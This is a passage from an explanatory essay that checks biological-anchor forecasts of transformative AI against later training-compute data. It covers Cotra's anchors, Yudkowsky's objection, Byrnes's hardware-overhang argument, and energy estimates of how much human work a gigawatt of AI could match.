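Developers have since trained models with much more computation than the unadjusted total. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) at about 5 × 10²⁶. The table converts these figures into human lifetimes of computation, using Open Philanthropy's range for the brain.

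| Brain's computation | Lifetime total | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2 | 5 |

Neither model had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough with current methods. It might still be enough for a method that learned as much from each word as a child does.

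Grok 4 also counts against Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ FLOP. Its training used only a twentieth of that, but her figure is based on 2020 methods. If methods have become three times as efficient every year since then, equivalent training would have taken about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, more than ten times the adjusted figure. Cotra was probably right to give the lifetime anchor little weight.

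### How the forecast has done

The threefold rate comes from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. He draws on a report card by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with Cotra's assumptions and those of Tom Davidson's later version of her model.

Crox combined the growth in computation with the gains from better methods. The forecasts had assumed that this "effective" computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. The forecasts were fairly accurate about spending and chip prices. Their largest error was in assuming that better methods would add 30% a year, when they added 200%.

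Cotra had based that rate mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet measure progress towards it directly. According to Alexander, later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program had become easy. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

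Davidson's version gave a date of 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it. A rough check with Cotra's own anchors gives a similar answer. With growth of 10.7-fold a year from Grok 4's 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2025, developers would reach the short-horizon total in 2028 and the medium-horizon total around the end of 2030. These dates depend on companies increasing their spending at the same pace, which they can't do indefinitely.

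Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³. Growing by that much would take 23 years at Cotra's rate and under 13 at the measured rate.

METR and Cotra use "horizon" to mean different things. METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is, while Cotra's measures how much experience it takes to judge an attempt during training. Alexander mixes the two when he thinks AI's progress has ruled out the shortest horizons because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is a very short horizon in Cotra's sense. Yet in May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, where 16 hours is the most it can reliably measure with its current tasks. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training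 can contribute a lot to a model's ability to do tasks that take people hours.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks these forecasts can't work, whichever biological quantity they start from. In his view, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, which forecasters can graph, and on two things they can't: how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge.

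He sees no better reason to match machines to brains on FLOP than on power. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. Machines will also use computation differently from brains. For example, a chip can imitate a thousand neurons working at once by doing a thousand steps in a row, but slow neurons can't imitate a fast sequence. A task that needs a vast number of operations in a brain might need few in a chip.

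One reply is that computation has been a much better guide to AI's abilities than power has. Models have improved fairly regularly as developers used more computation to train them, and extra power helps mainly by making more computation possible.

Cotra's defenders also treat her result as a loose upper limit, and Epoch AI mentions this reading too. On this reading, if training an enormous network would work, then by the time a company can afford to do it, somebody will have done it or found a cheaper method. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew whether the enormous network would work. He suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would stop improving them not far beyond GPT-3's level.

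They haven't stopped, though developers have also added a lot of reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so this doesn't test the effect of size alone. Alexander considers long reasoning an important change, but not the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky expected to make the calculations irrelevant. He does give Yudkowsky credit for arguing that if existing methods had been on course to take until the 2050s, researchers would have looked for faster ones, so 2050 was probably too late either way. That verdict is provisional because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

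Yudkowsky's criticism applies most strongly to forecasts that treat a single biological number as the answer. Cotra's model was useful mainly because it listed its assumptions separately, so Crox could find the faulty one and replace it.

### Human-level AI on modest hardware

Every working brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible on 20 watts. It doesn't prove that silicon can manage the same, or that anyone will soon discover how. Steven Byrnes explores what would follow if someone did in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). He starts from assumptions that he doesn't fully believe:

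1. Human intelligence depends on a particular learning algorithm.
2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, which include today's language models.
3. People could understand it, but nobody has worked it out yet.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

On these assumptions, training would need less than the lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP. 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of what a computer needs to imitate the brain's activity, and programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could skip most of the imitation. Byrnes gives the example of a 30-neuron circuit that passes a wave of activity round and round. A simulation would have to track every neuron and connection, but a program could produce the same rhythm by calculating a sine wave in one line of code.

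He therefore rejects Cotra's thousandfold increase. Estimates of the brain's FLOP/s already convert neurons into the operations a chip would need, so he thinks adding a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Her point about data wouldn't apply either, because an algorithm like the brain's should need about as much data as a brain does.

Training such a model would take little energy by current standards. At Sharma's assumed efficiency of 10¹² FLOP per joule, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280 megawatt-hours, a seventh of the energy used for Olmo 3's final training runs. Training could also take much less than 30 years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days, so ten times as much computation would take 140 days on the same hardware, if the new algorithm could be split among many chips as well as AlphaStar's was.

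Given his assumptions, Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training would cost under $10 million and large-scale use would follow within ten years of the discovery. He allows three to six years to build the software and chips. Deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to a language model with a billion parameters, but a new method could reuse much of what engineers built in that time.

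He calls this situation a hardware overhang, meaning that the world would already have far more computing power than the new algorithm needed. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 training runs with the new algorithm. AI might then improve very quickly, because nobody would have to wait for new data centres.

**Memory** is a practical obstacle to running a brain-sized network. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that one graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for such a network at the brain's speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could run about 1,000 copies of it. Byrnes expects that around 400 chips might be enough. An AI company could easily provide either number, but both are too many for a robot or a hobbyist. An algorithm that needed much less memory than the brain would remove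 this obstacle, but nobody knows whether one exists.

Cannell bases his own view of sudden progress on physical limits. If brains were a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching them, and AI might greatly shorten that period by speeding up research. If brains are already near the limit, machines that match them would have little room left to improve, so progress would then be slower. In that case, Cannell also expects AI to resemble a brain and to need something like an upbringing.

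His conclusion doesn't follow, even if he is right about the limit. A brain runs on 20 watts, but a data centre can use millions of times as much power, so a machine much less efficient than a brain could still do far more by being larger or running many copies. The limits also apply to the energy each operation needs, while Byrnes's argument is about needing fewer operations. Even within those limits, chips could probably become about 200 times more energy-efficient at the same precision.

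Scale has so far explained progress in AI better than any single discovery. In Crox's figures, the computation used for training grew 3.6-fold a year, and better methods added a further factor of three a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for a little under half of the combined growth. They also depend partly on scale, because researchers need a lot of computation to test ideas, as they did for Olmo 3.

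Many small improvements could eventually reduce training compute to the level that Byrnes describes. If methods keep getting three times as efficient every year, a model as good as Grok 4 will need only 10²⁴ FLOP by about 2031. This gradual progress wouldn't require a secret algorithm, but it also wouldn't give models a person's ability to learn from little data, which BabyLM entrants are still far from achieving. Their failure is weak evidence about the chance of a sudden breakthrough, since there would be little warning before somebody had the missing idea.

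### How much work a gigawatt can do

Energy could still limit how much work AI does, however clever it becomes. Sharma calculates the limit by multiplying the available power by the share that goes to AI and by the FLOP a chip performs per joule. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If all of it ran AI chips at 10¹² FLOP per joule, they would perform:

10⁹ watts × 10¹² FLOP per joule = 10²¹ FLOP/s

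If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a gigawatt of AI hardware matches the computation of a million brains. At 10¹⁶, which Sharma uses as a central value, it matches 100,000. The same gigawatt would power 50 million brains at 20 watts each, or 10 million whole bodies at 100 watts. By this count, people do 50 to 500 times as much computation as machines for the same power, if we ignore the rest of the body.

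However, this count of brain-equivalents (the machine's FLOP/s divided by a brain's) measures only computing. We can't use it to work out how many people's work a model can do, because a model may need much more or much less computation than a brain for a given task. Energy per task is more informative. The next table uses the earlier figures to estimate how many people, working at their usual speed, a gigawatt of AI could match.

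| Task | Energy used by the machine | People matched by one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Producing words at talking speed | 2.6 joules per word | 115 million |
| Solving AIME problems, compared with a contestant who gets all 15 right | 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, chips only | 4 to 133 million |
| Coding job of 200,000 tokens that takes a programmer an hour | 117 Wh | 8.5 million |
| The same job, if it takes a programmer a full day | 117 Wh | 68 million |

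For tasks like these, a gigawatt of AI can do the work of many times more people than its brain-equivalent count. The coding figures are probably too high, because they assume the agent succeeds every time and needs no help.

The Bun port gives a much lower number. It used about $165,000 of computing, and Sumner guesses that it replaced about 6,000 hours of engineers' work. Nobody has published how much electricity the port used. If electricity made up 5% of the price and cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the port used about 83 megawatt-hours, or 14 kilowatt-hours for each hour of work replaced. At that rate, a gigawatt would do the work of only about 73,000 engineers. If electricity made up 1% of the price, the figure would be about 360,000 engineers.

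The port may have needed so much more energy because agents on a long project reread large amounts of text, check each other's work and redo whatever fails. A gigawatt may therefore do the work of fewer people on long, difficult jobs than the million brain-equivalents imply, though it does the work of many more when writing ordinary text.

Electricity is unlikely to make such work too expensive. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power costs $100,000 an hour, while 73,000 engineers paid $150 an hour each would cost about $11 million an hour. Companies could therefore pay far more for power than they do now, but they would still have to wait for power stations, grid connections and chips.

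Sharma argues that the world's energy supply leaves plenty of room for AI to grow. Data centres averaged about 47 gigawatts in 2024, a quarter of one percent of the world's primary energy use, and most of that power didn't go to AI. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 110 gigawatts by 2030. If all the world's energy went to AI, it would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. This figure only indicates how far away the physical limit is, because reaching it would leave no energy for food, heating or transport.

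The number of people a gigawatt can match can also change quickly, while new power stations take years to build. The steep fall in Gemini's energy per prompt over one year suggests how fast that change can be. But developers often use such savings to run larger models or let them reason for longer, so the energy needed for the hardest tasks may fall more slowly.

### Uneven abilities

Each of these arguments relies on some idea of human-level AI, but machines are not matching people at everything at about the same time. By late 2026, they were far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind at others. Models could solve competition mathematics problems and port a large program in days, yet they learned far less than a child from the same amount of text. Robots could outrun champion runners but still struggled to handle cloth.

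More computation has helped AI most with tasks where text is plentiful or a computer can check the answers. It has helped less with learning on the job and with tasks that have little training data, such as handling unfamiliar objects. A brain does all of these tasks on the same 20 watts, but its total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s doesn't show how much computation each one needs, so the total is a poor guide to which human abilities machines will match next.
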